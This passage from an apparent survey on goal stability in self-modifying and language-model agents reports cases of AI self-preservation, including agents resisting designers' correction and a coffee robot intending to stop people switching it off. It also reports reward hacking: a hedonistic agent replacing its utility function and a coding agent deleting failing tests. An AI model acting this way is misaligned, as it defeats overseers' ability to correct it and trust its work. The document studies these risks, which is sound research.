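The simplest way around Löb's theorem is for each agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be standard set theory. T₁ adds axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ does the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. The seventh successor uses T₀ and cannot approve another in this way.

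Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would only postpone the problem. One can extend the sequence of theories past all the finite numbers, but every descent from there still ends after finitely many steps. Each successor can also prove fewer theorems than its predecessor, although a rewrite is usually meant to make the agent more capable.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the descent. In one of them, each theory trusts the next, and all have the same strength. Without a restriction, T₀ could prove that T₁ proves everything T₀ does, so T₀ would trust itself and be inconsistent. They therefore make Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as set theory. If set theory is consistent, every number meets this condition, and each theory can verify this for its own number. But no theory in the sequence can prove that *every* number meets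 it, which it would need to do to trust itself.

However, T₀ also proves that set theory is inconsistent, because it can derive a contradiction from the assumption that every number passes, and a number can fail only if set theory is inconsistent. An agent with this theory could trust its successors indefinitely, but it would be wrong about mathematics if set theory is consistent.

Another of their constructions uses an unspecified number k, which counts how many more times the agent may trust a successor. The designers can show that k may be as large as they like, but the agent cannot show that k is still above zero, so its conclusions have to be conditional on that. It is also unclear what k would mean to the agent.

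Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true things, in which each theory proves that the next is right about a limited class of statements. These have the form "at every time t, something holds", where a program can check each case, such as "at every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world". The class excludes "the button will eventually get pressed", because no amount of waiting can refute it. An agent can therefore approve any number of rewrites on the ground that they will never cause a certain kind of harm.

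Fallenstein and Soares extend this to expected utility when later rewards count for less. For any time t, they add the new action's rewards up to t to the most that could still follow. If the action is worse than the default overall, this total must fall below the default's rewards at some finite time. So "the action is at least as good as the default" becomes a statement about all finite times, which the theories can handle as long as a program can compute the rewards. Fallenstein and Soares regard this as a partial solution.

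The obstacle also affects the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The machine must compare a rewrite with carrying on unchanged, which requires it to reason about its own future proofs. Because it cannot prove that its theory is consistent, it cannot rule out that it would "prove" some arbitrary policy good and by luck select the best one. It therefore cannot prove that a rewrite would be better than carrying on.

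### Whether a finite agent has this problem

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that agents in the physical world can avoid the obstacle. Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern theories about infinitely many numbers, but by one physical estimate the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁴ bits of information over the next trillion years, so an agent could use a theory about finitely many things. In arithmetic on a clock with only the hours 0, 1 and 2, for example, "for every x, x + 0 = x" is shorthand for three sums, which one can look up in a table. One could likewise, in principle, settle every statement in a finite theory by checking cases, so the theory is consistent and every question in it has an answer.

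Hibbard concedes that the tables for a real environment would be far too large to write down. An agent would have to replace them with equations and procedures, then search for proofs that it might never find. He also points out that a finite theory has numbers for only finitely many proofs, so it cannot express its own consistency in the usual way.

His argument does show that the obstacle can sometimes be avoided. Suppose the successor may use only proofs of up to a thousand lines, with each line limited in length. The robot could then check every such proof and, for each action, find a proof that it is safe or establish that none exists, which Löb's theorem does not rule out. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and once the robot had checked them all, it would know everything the successor could prove.

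The robot needs a short, general reason to trust the successor's proofs, and a limit on memory does not supply one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and processing speed, so an agent that keeps the infinite theory cannot avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem just by being finite. This does not refute Hibbard, whose agents would give up the infinite theory altogether.

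Hibbard also objects that proofs about the world are never certain, because they depend on assumptions about which environments are likely and whether the agent's memory is reliable. Yudkowsky agrees that first-order logic fits most environments badly, but defends the work as a first step. He argues that someone who could not say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power would have no hope of building a real chess program. A commenter on his post replied that there are so many possible AI designs that work on any one of them will probably be irrelevant.

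### When an agent will want to change its own utility function

An agent that maximises expected utility can decide whether to change its goal without a proof, by estimating what would happen if it changed the goal and comparing that with keeping it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when such an agent would want to change its goal. In their model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the utility function it will use from the next step on.

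Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. Because of a bug, it can also send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it sends the command depends on how its designers defined the value of a future:

- A *hedonistic* value function scores each future step by the utility function the agent will have then.
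- An *ignorant* value function uses the current utility function, but assumes that the agent will go on choosing as it does now even if it rewrites itself.
- A *realistic* value function uses the current utility function and predicts how the rewritten agent would really behave.

Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 per move if it keeps trying to win and 0.1 if it stops, and each move counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A steady reward of r per move is then worth r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r.

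| Value function | Keep the utility function | Replace it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold generally. For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to switch to a utility function that gives everything the top score. In the worst case, it then acts only to survive and keep receiving that score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself and may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original utility function in the situations that actually arise. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

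Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues remove that condition, so their result also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

The paper acknowledges that its theorem about realistic agents is close to a tautology, because such an agent by definition maximises its original utility. The theorem is more useful as a warning about the other two designs. It also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents had to prove. It covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports its rewards.

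Designers do not always want an agent to keep its goal. If they gave it the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, since exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

### Trusting choices one cannot predict

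Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply in the same way to reasoning with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this difference to look for conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility will tile. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it does not prefer to modify that later self when given the opportunity.

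Many agents fail this test because their preferences change once they learn what situation they are in. In a standard example, a being that can predict the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the flip, the same agent would have rewritten itself to pay if it could.

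*Updateless decision theory* removes this reason for rewriting. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays. In an earlier version of the theory, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each possible observation separately, while in UDT 1.1 it chooses all its responses at once, as a single policy.

Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is *fair*, meaning that outcomes depend on the agent's behaviour and not on how it reached its decisions. But UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later choice. That calculation would also be far too large for a realistic agent.

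UDT 1.0 is closer to an agent that thinks as it goes along, but its separate choices can fail to fit together. Suppose it has to press a red or green button twice, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it is 80 per cent sure that its other choice will be red, then red is worth $4 and green only $2. It would do better to rewrite itself so that it always presses green. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases, and their main one makes five assumptions:

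- **Limited self-modification.** A rewrite changes only one response, and cannot cause further rewrites.
- **Fairness.** Forcing a later response by a rewrite is worth the same as doing something that looks identical now and then freely choosing that response.
- **Faith in its own choices.** The agent expects the best later response to be worth at least as much as any response it can name now, even though it does not yet know which one is best.
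- **Coordination.** The later response that looks best by itself is also the best one in combination with the agent's present action.
- **Knowledge of its decision rule.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0.

The proof compares a rewrite that forces a response x with not rewriting:

1. By fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as an identical-looking action now followed by x.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and a later response.
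3. By faith and coordination, the best combination is worth no more than the best present action followed by whatever the decision rule then selects.
4. The agent knows that it will follow the rule anyway, so this is the value of simply not rewriting.

This gives an agent a reason to trust its later self without knowing what that self will do. But the assumption of faith is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which can bring back problems of self-reference. They describe their results as mathematical sketches, and leave open how to extend them to agents that are uncertain about the results of their own calculations.

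*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens the assumption of faith for an agent that makes similar choices many times and learns from the rewards. A rewrite can look better than not rewriting by at most the amount by which the agent misjudges its later choices, and this error shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. One version of the result still assumes that the probability of one response does not depend on which other response the agent makes. Because the error shrinks only on average, the result also gives limited assurance against a single bad rewrite, which could remove the goal permanently.

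Demski and colleagues hope that the same approach will eventually cover an AI system's trust in people. Unlike the realistic chess agent, a system that trusted its designers in this sense would not want to interfere when they tried to correct it. None of their theorems proves this yet.

### Letting goals change at a controlled pace

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, thinks that an advanced system will change its goals and that designers should try to control how fast. He doubts that a fixed part, such as a built-in veto, would restrain the system for long, because the adaptable parts would find ways round it or the system would persuade or bribe someone to remove it. He proposes giving the system a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals change.

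His method relies on *contraction mappings*. A function F is a contraction if it brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor c below 1:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y),

where d measures distance. Suppose two delivery robots give punctuality a weight from 0 to 100, and at each revision the new weight is half the old one plus 30.

| Revision | Robot A | Robot B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
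| Start | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 65 | 55 | 10 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 57.5 | 5 |

Here c is ½. Both robots approach 60, the one weight that the rule leaves unchanged. By the contraction mapping theorem, every contraction on a suitable space has exactly one such fixed point, and repeated revision leads to it from any starting point. So the robots' goals become stable, but the weights their designers originally chose have no effect on the weight they approach.

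Goertzel's metagoal applies the idea to successive changes in one system's goals. If G(t) stands for the goals at time t and N is the interval between comparisons, it requires

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N)).

Each change must be less than c times the previous one. If c is ½ and the first change is 4 points, the next three are less than 2, 1 and ½, and the goals move less than 8 points in total. If c is 0.99, the same first change allows a total of up to 400 points, which is four times the robots' scale. The metagoal therefore keeps a system near its original goals only if the first change is small and c is well below 1.

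Goertzel argues that a system with this metagoal will, on average, evolve as a contraction, but this does not follow from the inequality alone. One robot could move from 100 towards 92 in steps of just under 4, 2, 1 and so on, while another moved from 20 towards 28. Both would satisfy the metagoal, yet they would never get closer than about 64 points, so the process would not be a contraction. Designers who want the original goals to matter may prefer this, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

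Real goal systems fit the conditions badly in other ways. Goals written as sentences have no obvious measure of distance between them. "Deliver every parcel" and "deliver every parcel except medicines" differ by two words, but the difference could be fatal. Goals can also change abruptly. In Khan and Lespérance's example, a single bankruptcy made the agent stop pursuing two goals and take up a third. Goertzel responds by describing the system with probabilities, which may change smoothly even when single decisions do not. Any guarantee then concerns only what is likely, so a particular system could still make a large jump.

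He lists several such weaknesses. The system may put too little effort into the metagoal, random events may push the goals apart faster than the metagoal brings them together, and rare disasters may outweigh long periods of stability. The system might also gradually find ways around the metagoal as it rewrites itself. Even if all goes well, he expects the goals to keep fluctuating slightly. In more flexible versions of the proposal, the system may also revise the metagoal and the measure of distance, so a large change could more easily count as a small one.

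For goals that should keep evolving at a moderate pace, Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point for any continuous function from a suitable set to itself, even if the function is not a contraction. However, there may be more than one fixed point, and repeated revision may not lead to any of them. For example, repeatedly rotating a disc by a quarter turn leaves the centre in place, but every other point keeps circling it. The system would have to search for an approximate fixed point, and Goertzel argues that this would require it to understand itself well. He also suggests combining the approaches, so that a system lets its goals evolve when it can predict the effects and holds them steady when it cannot. He only sketches the proofs and recommends trying the metagoals in existing systems.

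SingularityNET, an AI organisation to which Goertzel belongs, introduced a broader framework, MetaMo, in 2025. According to Coinlive, it combines category theory, functional analysis and topology to guide the design of self-modifying agents that change their goals gradually and safely. singnet's *MetaMo Prototype* is a more modest program that chooses an assistant's next step, such as answering, searching or asking for clarification. A language model first rates the request on qualities such as urgency and ambiguity. A separate engine then updates a lasting record of goals and "anti-goals" and helps to select the step. This process does not test whether the goals would survive a rewrite of the program.

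## Language-model agents: goals in trained weights, in written instructions and in logic

MetaMo's assistant relies on a language model, a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. In a language-model agent, a program runs the model in a loop, carries out each action the model chooses, such as running code or sending an email, and feeds the results back as text. The most capable AI agents of 2026 work this way. They can discuss their goals fluently, name their subgoals and give a reason for each. But no stored formula fixes those goals. The instructions are ordinary text, and the model's response to them depends on billions of numerical weights.

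"The agent's goal" can therefore mean any of three things. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug.

| Sense | Example |
|---|---|
| The goal in the instructions | "Fix the bug so that all the tests pass." |
| The goal the agent states | "I am correcting the date calculation." |
| The goal its behaviour serves | Getting the tests to pass, even by deleting the ones that fail |

In Doyle's SEAN, the goals the program reports would match the goals it acts on, because both would come from the same stored intention. In a language-model agent they may differ, and neither reading the instructions nor asking the agent is enough to find out which goals its behaviour serves.

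### Intention as a reason for choosing

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that applies to systems with no stored goals. On this definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if the outcome was a reason for its choice. The agent intended the outcome if guaranteeing that same outcome under some other action would make the other action at least as good for the agent. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

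In another of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. A small causal diagram represents this, with an arrow wherever one thing affects another:

D → I → U

D → C

D is Bob's decision, I is the insurance payment, C is the destruction of the car, and U is Bob's utility, meaning how good the result is for him. No arrow leads from C to U because he doesn't care about the car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to him and nothing else affects his utility.

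| What happens even if Bob lights no fire | Value of lighting it | Value of not lighting it | Did he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | |
| He gets the insurance payment | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 100 | 0 | No |

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The car does not meet this condition. Such a path is not enough to show intent, which also depends on how much each thing matters to the agent.

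The dentist's patient passes the test for the filling but not for the pain, because a guarantee that she would be in pain anyway would give her no reason to skip the appointment. Rao and Georgeff had to add possible worlds without pain to get this result. Here the designer has to supply the causal links and utilities instead.

Agents also intend the means to their ends. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and run the espresso machine, because it would skip either step if someone guaranteed that step's result. If people might switch it off before it has fetched the coffee, it also intends to stop them, even if nobody wrote that down as a goal.

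Some choices have several reasons, none of which is enough by itself. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she could help people without giving, keeping her money would be worth only 4, and the simple test would wrongly imply that she did not intend to help. But if she could have any two of the benefits without giving, keeping her money would be worth 8. The full definition therefore looks for a set of outcomes, Y, such that

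EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with the outcomes in Y fixed as π would have left them).

Here EU is expected utility, π is what the agent does and π′ is an alternative. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if this condition holds for Y and for no smaller part of it. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a set. The charity's newsletter, which is worth nothing to her, does not, because the condition would still hold for any such set without it.

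The diagram has to represent what the agent believes. In a standard philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Although Louis wanted his uncle dead, he did not intend this death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

### Testing for intentions from outside

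Nobody can directly read a neural network's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues give a second, behavioural definition, under which an agent intended an outcome if it behaves differently once an observer fixes that outcome in its environment. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always maximises its own utility, however the environment changes, and that departs from the alternative only for a real gain.

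They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. In one experiment, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of the trained agent, it still ran to the end. So getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running there, although the designers had rewarded it for getting coins. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it.

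Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural definition on GPT-4, a leading language model at the time.

| Situation | What GPT-4 did | What changed | What GPT-4 did then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user thinks he is having a heart attack and asks about aspirin | Told him to call for help | An ambulance is already on its way | Advised taking aspirin unless allergic |
| GPT-4 has to get the user to say "banana" | Hinted at a yellow fruit | The user has already said "banana" | Stopped hinting |
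| The same | Hinted at a yellow fruit | The user has said "apple" | Kept hinting |
| The user wants instructions for making an explosive translated from French | Translated them | The user already knows how to make it | Refused |

Under the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to seek help and to say "banana", but not to say "apple". In a further test, it knew that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and it first tried to get him to say "monkey".

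The last row is a problem for the definition, which, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions so that the user would learn to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may have recognised what it was translating only when the added sentence named the explosive, or the sentence may have changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. An experimenter usually has to add words to a language model's prompt to guarantee it an outcome, and those words may have other effects. The tests are also single demonstrations on an old model and don't measure how often each response occurs.

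A system can clearly meet the behavioural definition of intention without being able to reason about its goal. For example, a thermostat stays off if a second heater keeps the room at twenty degrees, so by this definition it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it fits best where a system behaves like a rational agent.

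### Looking inside the network

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of an entire grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

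The share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

Keys had a stranger effect:

| Grid | Result |
|---|---|
| A door blocks the way and a key opens it | The model took the key and reached the goal every time |
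| There is a key but no door | It reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, and took the useless key in 17 per cent |
| Two paths are equally short, and one has a useless key on it | It took the key in 67.3 per cent of runs |

A model indifferent to the key would presumably have taken it about half the time on the last grid. On the grid with no door, three-quarters of the model's mistakes were moves towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, its weights made it deviate slightly from the goal in its instructions.

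The researchers then trained *probes*, small programs that predict a fact from the activations. Their best probe for the map identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It was poor at finding walls, but on average it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. A simpler probe did much worse, so the network does not seem to store the map in a simple form.

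The decoded maps may explain some of the mistakes. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, as would happen if the model represented the goal in the wrong place and moved towards it. But with only four possible moves, some of these matches would occur by chance. Overall, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were right on the decoded map, compared with about 87 per cent on the real grid.

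Other probes tested whether the model encoded plans. A probe predicted the next move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the model reasoned in text about its move, and 66 per cent of the time afterwards. The best probe predicted the next five moves correctly in only 7 per cent of cases, though random guessing would be right in about 0.1 per cent. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the model reasoned, which may mean that reasoning shifts the network from representing the grid to choosing a step.

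A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text, so they leave open whether the network uses the information. They studied one fairly small model on one task, with the goal fully visible. Their probes also found only the goal's location, not whose goal it is or when it lapses.

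### One instruction, two formulas

A designer who wants such statements can translate the agent's instructions into logic and have a separate program enforce them. Few engineers can write temporal logic, but language models can now do much of the translation. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand.

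| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct at least once in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

Developers have since released stronger models, which may well do better. But the hardest requirement was hard because of its meaning, not its length. It allows the manual override of an automatic setting except during two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. Write p for "override is permitted", e for "EMCON is active" and h for "HERO is active". In slightly simplified form, two candidate translations are:

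- **A:** G((¬e ∧ ¬h) → p). Whenever neither condition is active, override is permitted.
- **B:** G(p → (¬e ∧ ¬h)). Whenever override is permitted, neither condition is active.

| Situation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither condition is active, override permitted | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Neither condition is active, override refused | Violated | Satisfied |
| EMCON is active, override permitted | Satisfied | Violated |
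| EMCON is active, override refused | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The models often produced formulas like A, which looks right but does not forbid an override during EMCON. B forbids it but would let the system refuse every override. The requirement presumably means both A and B. Only 17 per cent of the attempts were correct, and four of the six models failed on all five attempts.

The phrase "during EMCON and HERO conditions" in the English sentence is also ambiguous. It could mean during either condition or only when both are active at once, in which case ¬e ∧ ¬h should be ¬(e ∧ h). Logic cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what whoever wrote the requirement wanted.

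Another short requirement, that only the user who started a call may talk and other users may only listen, caused similar trouble. Many of the formulas covered only the talker or only the listeners. But every model always succeeded with a longer requirement about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens. The wording of that requirement closely follows the structure of a temporal formula.

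Newcomb and Ochoa counted only two syntax errors in the whole experiment, but 23 cases in which a formula could be true although the requirement was violated. Restricting a model to well-formed formulas, as *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) does, therefore leaves the main difficulty unsolved, since A and B are both well formed. Several newer systems add other safeguards. *LTLGuard* (2026) pairs small language models with symbolic reasoning, and *NeuroSTAR* (2026) guides the translation with automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) checks meaning and uses a statistical method to decide when to trust a translation. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) is for machines that must translate instructions while they act.

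Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer would not have corrected the translation of the override requirement, because most of the models kept making the same mistake. A person has to check the formula. One older tool, nl2spec, lists which phrase of the instruction became which part of the formula, so the user can correct one part without rewriting the rest. Newcomb and Ochoa also recommend drawing the formula as a timeline. For the override, it might be enough to show the user the four situations in the table and ask which should be allowed.

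### Checking plans and recording reasons

Once someone has approved a formula, a program can check the agent's plans against it. For example, if a language model plans errands for an office robot that must never use the stairs and must eventually be charged, the program can check each plan against the formula G ¬stairs ∧ F charged.

1. The model proposes to take the stairs, deliver a parcel and return to the charger.
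2. The checker predicts the situation after each step. After the first, "stairs" is true, so it rejects the plan and reports the step and the part of the formula that failed.
3. The model proposes the lift instead.
4. The checker finds that "stairs" stays false throughout and that "charged" is true at the end, so it lets the robot start.

This division of labour lets the model suggest plans that no programmer anticipated, without making the checker depend on the model's description of itself. But the check can fail if the predictions or labels are wrong. For example, if the robot's software does not classify a fire escape as stairs, the checker will approve a plan that uses one. Newcomb and Ochoa found 29 cases of badly formulated basic statements, which were among the most common faults they identified. The robot must also be unable to act without passing the check.

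A more ambitious design gives the language model the structure of a belief-desire-intention agent. Such an agent turns observations into beliefs, removes contradictions among them, generates desires, filters these into intentions and plans how to carry them out. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers that use machine learning for at least one of these steps, 50 of them with language models. Most of the papers, 81 in all, concern planning or the representation of beliefs. Only seven deal with revising beliefs, and most of those contain little about resolving conflicts. Work on generating desires is also scarce. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers avoid these steps because they require formal checks, which are hard to apply to a neural network. The steps in which an agent would reason about its goals are therefore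 among those where machine learning has been used least.

In many of these systems the beliefs are just text. The agent Reflexion, for example, writes down the feedback it receives, reflects on it and stores the result for later attempts. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter record in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*. Their *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them, lets a program record details such as which beliefs motivated a desire, which desire an intention fulfils, what justifies each of them, and when each began and ended. They have connected it to a rule-based agent platform, which can turn the stored records into working beliefs and back.

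They also compared the answers of GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, with and without the ontology. In two of nine reasoning tests, the ontology helped the model find an inconsistency it had otherwise missed. In the other seven it made no difference. One of the extra findings, that buying water filters while at work is contradictory, is doubtful because people order things from their desks.

The vocabulary covers much of what Doyle wanted SEAN to know about itself. But SEAN's records controlled its intentions, so defeating the reasons for an intention removed it. If a language model fills in the "justification" field after it has chosen an action, the entry is only another stated goal. For the entry to control the intention, the program would have to check the record before acting and drop any intention whose justification has lapsed.

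### When the agent asks why it follows instructions

Some alignment researchers expect capable agents to start reasoning about their own top-level goals, and fear that they will reach conclusions their makers did not intend. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train agents to carry out long tasks. This requires an agent to divide a goal into subgoals and, after finishing one, to work out what it was for.
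2. An agent that can ask why it is sorting product reviews, and answer that the user wants to choose a product, can also ask why it is doing what the user wants.
3. Nothing in the agent states the answer precisely. Training shaped its behaviour, and several different top-level goals might fit that behaviour.
4. An agent that misunderstands its goal is likely to fail at it, so it has a reason to investigate.
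5. While investigating, it may consider situations very unlike its training, such as having far more power. Its good behaviour in training is then weak evidence about what it will conclude.
6. If it has a lasting memory, it may act on a single such conclusion from then on.

The agent might conclude that "following instructions" only ever meant acting on suggestions in its text, which it can write itself. It might decide that preventing harm matters more than letting people choose. Or it might notice that a change of goal would ruin its current project, and decide to prevent any such change.

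One reply is that an agent has nothing to gain by questioning its highest goal, because an agent meant to fetch coffee will not fetch it if it stops wanting to. This is a reason not to abandon a clear goal, but the argument concerns vague goals, and interpreting a vague goal can be part of pursuing it. Another reply is that a well-behaved agent will choose good goals when it reflects, much as kind children usually become kind adults. Defenders of the argument answer that language models lack the brain mechanisms, such as those behind empathy, that keep working in people while they reconsider their values.

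Training may also discourage such reasoning. An agent that changes its goal halfway through a task usually fails the task, and training then makes the change less likely. But the same training rewards an agent for working out what a vague request means, which is a similar skill. Developers can also monitor the agent's written reasoning and intervene when it begins to reinterpret its goals. This should help as long as the written reasoning reflects what drives the agent and developers are willing to pay for the monitoring.

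Each step is plausible, but the probability that all of them occur is hard to judge, and there is little direct evidence. An experimenter could prompt an agent to reason at length about its goals and then compare its goals in all three senses. If the agent announces a new goal but responds as before when outcomes are guaranteed, only its description of its goal may have changed. It would be more worrying if the agent behaved differently but still described its old goal.

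A formula in a separate checker could block some of the actions that follow from such conclusions, though it would not stop an agent from reaching them. The protection is weaker if the agent's own language model translates the instructions into logic, because a change in how the model interprets "harm" could then change the formula.

### Principles in prose

Developers can also try to guide the agent's judgement directly. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the spec a "formal framework", but its principles are written in ordinary prose, not logic. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says that models must increasingly "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

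The update organises the Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises:

- **Faithfulness to human intent:** understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. OpenAI treats this as the foundation.
- **Harm minimisation:** respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.
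- **Honesty and transparency:** being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of.
- **Human agency:** strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
- **Care:** attending to the people affected, following relevant norms and doing reliable work.

A "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within both. This resembles a ranked list of goals, but a new section also tells the model to use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend.

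Suppose a user tells an assistant to cancel all her meetings tomorrow, and her calendar includes a hospital appointment. In logic, the instruction might become

∀m ((Meeting(m) ∧ Tomorrow(m)) → Cancelled(m)).

Whether the assistant cancels the appointment then depends on whether someone has classified hospital appointments as meetings. A model that follows the Spec well would infer that she probably did not mean the hospital appointment, and would leave it alone or ask her. But nobody can prove that it will. The Spec's prose can influence the model only through training or as part of its instructions, and its effect depends on what the model has learned. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the update to the Spec and is exploring new training methods, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

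Prose also leaves hard cases open. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so the examples do not teach a model what to do when those considerations conflict. Writers of formulas face hard cases too, as the override requirement shows, but they can work out exactly what a formula permits in each case and then discover that the formula is wrong.

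### What automatic proof changes

In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, and computers checked some of the proofs line by line. This weakens an old objection to writing goals in logic, that the proofs are too hard to find. Khan could specify an agent that adopts a plan only if it fits all its other goals, but had no practical program for such an agent. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised Gewirth's argument largely by hand. AI provers should make both kinds of work easier. They may also make it practical to prove that a robot's control software satisfies the formula that states its goal, instead of only testing the software.

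Löb's theorem still applies however good provers become, and a proof about the world is only as reliable as its premises. A proof also can't establish that a formula expresses what its author meant. An AI prover could show that a ship's control system satisfies formula A, and a checker could confirm every line, but the system could still allow an override during EMCON. Provers can help people notice such mistakes. An engineer can ask whether the formula permits an override during EMCON and get a reliable answer. But she or a program has to think of the question, and she has to know which answer she wants to see that something is wrong.

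Better search for proofs can even make a faulty formula more dangerous, because the system is more likely to find an unintended way to satisfy it. Suppose a delivery robot has the goal

∀x (OnList(x) → Delivered(x)),

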